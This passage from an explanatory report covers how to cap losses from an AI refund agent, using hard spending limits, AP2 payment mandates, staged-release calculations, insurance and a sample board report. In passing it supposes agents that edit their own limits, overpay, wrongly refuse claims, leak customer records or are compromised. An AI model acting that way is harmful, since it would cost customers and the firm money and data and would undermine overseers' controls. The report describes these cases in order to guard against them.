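| Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital threshold | Reject payments that would take a customer or the day's total past its limit |
| Reject orders outside price or size limits, singly or over a short period | Reject payments above $500, and sudden bursts of payments |
| Reject orders that look like duplicates | Reject a second refund for the same purchase |
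| Restrict trading systems to approved people and accounts | Let only the approved agent issue refunds |
| Send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades | Send auditors a record of each payment at once |

The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but doesn't specify their values. It also doesn't require brokers to estimate how often their trading software goes wrong.

Brokers must keep the financial controls under their "direct and exclusive control", and the refund company should do the same. An instruction telling the agent not to pay more than $500 is not a cap, because the agent may misread it. A limit that the agent has permission to edit is not a cap either.

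The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the accident and did not prevent it. The rule requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

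FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, lists periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left its router with those that entered it. A refund company can easily make a similar comparison and stop the agent if it issues more refunds than customers have requested.

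### Spending limits for AI agents

Payment companies now offer similar limits for agents that shop on a person's behalf. Google announced one open design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes it as a way to constrain agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy".

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be there to approve a purchase signs a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may do. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a mandate can set, including the size of each payment, a total budget, the permitted sellers, and how often and on which dates the agent may pay. The provider of the payment credentials checks each payment against the mandate. It must use deterministic code for this check, even if it uses a language model for other work, and must refuse any payment whose mandate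 contains a limit it doesn't recognise. AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

Visa puts the limits in its own network. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can set dollar limits, restrict the agent to certain merchant categories, or ask to approve purchases as they happen. Skyfire, a San Francisco start-up, lets users put money into a separate account for the agent, VentureBeat reports. This is probably the easiest cap to understand, because the agent can't spend money that isn't in the account.

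Limits on separate permissions add up. An agent with 50 active mandates of $1,000 each can spend $50,000, so the user needs to track the total.

### How many cases to release

A cap also lets a company release an agent sooner. Suppose a test gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, and no failure can cost more than a known amount. The average loss over the next *n* cases is then at most *n* × upper bound × largest loss. Setting this equal to the budget gives

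further cases allowed = budget ÷ (upper confidence bound × largest loss)

After 30,000 trials with no serious or severe failures, the upper bound on the rate of such failures is 1 in 10,000. With the $100,000 that the company allots to severe failures, the formula gives:

| Largest loss in one case | Further cases allowed | Time at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 1,000 | under 9 hours |
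| $50,000 | 20,000 | about a week |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | about 10 weeks |
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | a year |

The largest loss in the formula must be the most that can be lost in one case. If the company capped each payment at $500 but let the agent make 20 payments in a case, the largest loss would be $10,000 and the formula would allow only 100,000 cases.

The formula limits the average loss, so the actual loss can be higher. At the upper bound, releasing the agent for 1,000 cases without a cap has a 9.5% chance of at least one loss of $1,000,000, ten times the budget. With the $5,000 cap and 200,000 cases, the company should expect at most about 20 failures. If they are independent, there is a 95% chance of no more than 28, which would cost $140,000. The average loss is $100,000 for both releases, but the company can plan for the losses from the capped one.

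If the first stage goes well, the company can add its results to the evidence and calculate a larger second stage. Without a cap, this is impractically slow. A clean run of 1,000 cases would bring the total to 31,000 trials, which allows a second stage of only 1,033 cases. Reaching the 30 million clean trials needed for the severe tolerance would take more than 200 stages, each putting another $100,000 at risk.

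The $5,000 cap makes the second stage much larger. If all 200,000 cases in the first stage were clean, the company could release the agent for 1.5 million more, well over a year's work. But a live case counts as a clean trial only if somebody would have noticed a failure. A million-dollar payment would show up in the accounts without an audit, but a wrongly refused customer might never complain. If only audited cases counted, 2,000 audits a month would cover about 4,800 cases in ten weeks, and the next stage would be about 232,000 cases.

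### What caps miss

Many small losses can add up to a large one without exceeding any cap. If the agent wrongly pays out $50 in 20,000 cases a year, the company loses $1,000,000. That is about 55 wrong payments a day, which add less than $3,000 to a normal daily total of $100,000. Audits are much better than caps at finding this problem, because the cumulative sum chart would detect a failure rate of 2% in about two weeks.

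Spending limits also don't prevent harm that doesn't involve a payment. An agent that refused every claim would never reach its daily limit. The company needs a separate limit on refusals that stops the agent automatically, for example when the share of claims refused in an hour reaches twice the usual level.

Data disclosure needs limits on records rather than dollars. The agent handles about 114 cases an hour, so software could stop it from opening more than 300 customer records an hour. A leak could then expose the records of several hundred people in the first hour rather than the whole database. That would still be a serious breach, and delaying settlement would not help because leaked data cannot be recovered.

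The cap can also fail because of confusion over units. AP2 defines the limit on each payment in whole cents, but the example in its specification shows a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Its entry for the total budget doesn't state a unit. If a user enters 100,000 cents, meaning $1,000, and the software reads the number as dollars, the cap becomes $100,000.

Software may also record a limit without enforcing it, as at Knight. According to its documentation, Farigate, a gateway that checks agents' payments, records AP2's limits on total budget and frequency, but enforcing them is still "on the roadmap". These limits are harder to enforce than a limit on one payment because the software has to keep a running total. If 20 copies of the refund agent checked the day's total at once, each could find room for one more $500 payment, and together they could exceed the limit by almost $10,000.

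Another possible weakness is the time it takes to withdraw an agent's permission. *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, argues that AP2 has no way to revoke permission while an agent is running, so a compromised agent continues until somebody notices. BIAN is promoting its own protocol, and its criticism may be partly out of date because it uses names for mandates that don't appear in version 0.2 of AP2. Even so, the refund company should check that it can switch its agent off within minutes.

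The company can test a cap much more easily than it can test an agent. A million-dollar payment now goes out only if the agent orders it and the software fails to block it. To be 95% confident that both happen in fewer than 1 in 10 million cases, the company needs the 30,000 clean trials of the agent and about 4,500 tests in which the software blocks an oversized payment every time. Without the cap, it would need 30 million clean trials of the agent.

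The 4,500 tests have to resemble the mistakes the agent would really make, including those involving split payments, foreign currencies and many requests at once. The calculation covers only large payments, not other kinds of severe failure.

### Insurance

Insurance caps the company's own loss, but it became harder to rely on for AI during 2025 and 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI from ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers. They remove various combinations of cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation from general liability policies. A wrong refund is none of these, so the "absolute" exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 matters more to the refund company. It removes cover for nearly any use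 of AI from several kinds of policy, including those that cover professional mistakes.

It isn't clear how many insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions. In July 2026 one of the people who wrote them told Insurance Journal that he didn't know. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* cites industry estimates that a large majority of new commercial forms include them.

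Many other policies don't mention AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that existing cyber or property insurance may cover some losses, such as those from a failed logistics system. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that leaving AI unmentioned can also lead to a dispute when the company makes a claim. A company with an agent should ask its insurer to confirm in writing, before any loss occurs, whether its policy covers losses the agent causes.

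Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap in cover for AI agents. Armilla AI (2026), which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January. Its policy covers agents that make wrong decisions, misuse tools or disclose data. In November, Cowbell announced a policy for small American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and back the remaining risk with its own money.

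Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and InsuranceNewsNet reports that many exclude AI because there are almost no such claims. Specialist insurers test the system instead. Armilla includes an independent certification with each policy and draws on more than 500 earlier evaluations. According to Fortune (2025), the start-up AIUC hires auditors to try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and sets its prices partly by how safe the agent proves to be.

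These tests can't measure a rate of 1 in 10 million any better than the refund company's own tests can, so the insurer also caps its loss. Suppose it covers severe failures up to a total of $1,000,000 a year. If the agent is exactly at its tolerance, there is a 9.5% chance of a claim, and the expected payout for the year is $95,000. If the agent is at the upper bound of 1 in 10,000, it will have about 100 severe failures, and the insurer will almost certainly pay the full $1,000,000. A fair price could be anywhere between those two figures, but the insurer can't lose more than the limit, and the company bears any losses above it.

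An insurance policy may also not cover an agent that makes errors at its usual rate. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* explains that Armilla's original chatbot policy would have covered a case like Air Canada's only if the chatbot had performed well below expectations.

Even generous insurance doesn't reduce harm to others. It can compensate a customer who makes a claim, but not one who never learns that the agent wrongly refused her. It also can't make disclosed data private again. Cheaper premiums for safer agents may encourage a company to prevent failures, but a company that feels fully protected may take less care. The refund company's loss budget counts customers' losses as well as its own, so buying insurance is no reason to loosen its tolerances.

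### A one-page board report

The board needs to know which tolerances the company has demonstrated and who is taking responsibility for the others, but it doesn't need to see the formulas. The sample report below, for the refund agent, uses invented results from 30,000 randomly chosen past cases. All bounds are at 95% confidence.

| Tolerance | Evidence | Verdict | Cap in force | Who accepted what remains unproven |
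|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals: 0.3% | 135 failures (0.45%); true rate at least 0.39% | Outside | Clerks decide every refusal for damaged goods, the main source of errors | Nobody; the manager must fix the fault and retest |
| Wrongful small payments: 0.7% | 105 failures (0.35%); true rate at most 0.41% | Within | $500 per payment | Refunds manager, for differences between test and live cases |
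| Serious failures: 1 in 10,000 | None; true rate at most 1 in 10,000 | Within, narrowly | $5,000 per case and $200,000 per day | Chief risk officer, for a fault that affects many cases at once |
| Severe failures: 1 in 10 million | None; true rate at most 1 in 10,000. Software blocked all 4,500 oversized test payments | Undetermined | The same limits, with clerks approving bulk refunds | Chief risk officer, for 200,000 cases |
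| Data disclosures: 1 in 10 million | None; true rate at most 1 in 10,000 | Undetermined | Agent can open only the logged-in customer's record | The board |

The two kinds of minor failure add up to 0.8%, which is within the overall tolerance of 1%. If the report had combined them on a single line, the board would have seen no breach, even though the agent was refusing too many valid claims.

The last row needs the board's approval because the board had said it had no appetite for data disclosure, and the chief risk officer can't accept that risk on its behalf. If the directors won't accept it, the agent can't read customer records, and the company will have to keep its clerks.

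The approval covers one version of the agent for 200,000 cases, or about ten weeks. It ends sooner if the supplier changes the model, the company rewrites its returns policy, or any cap fails a test.
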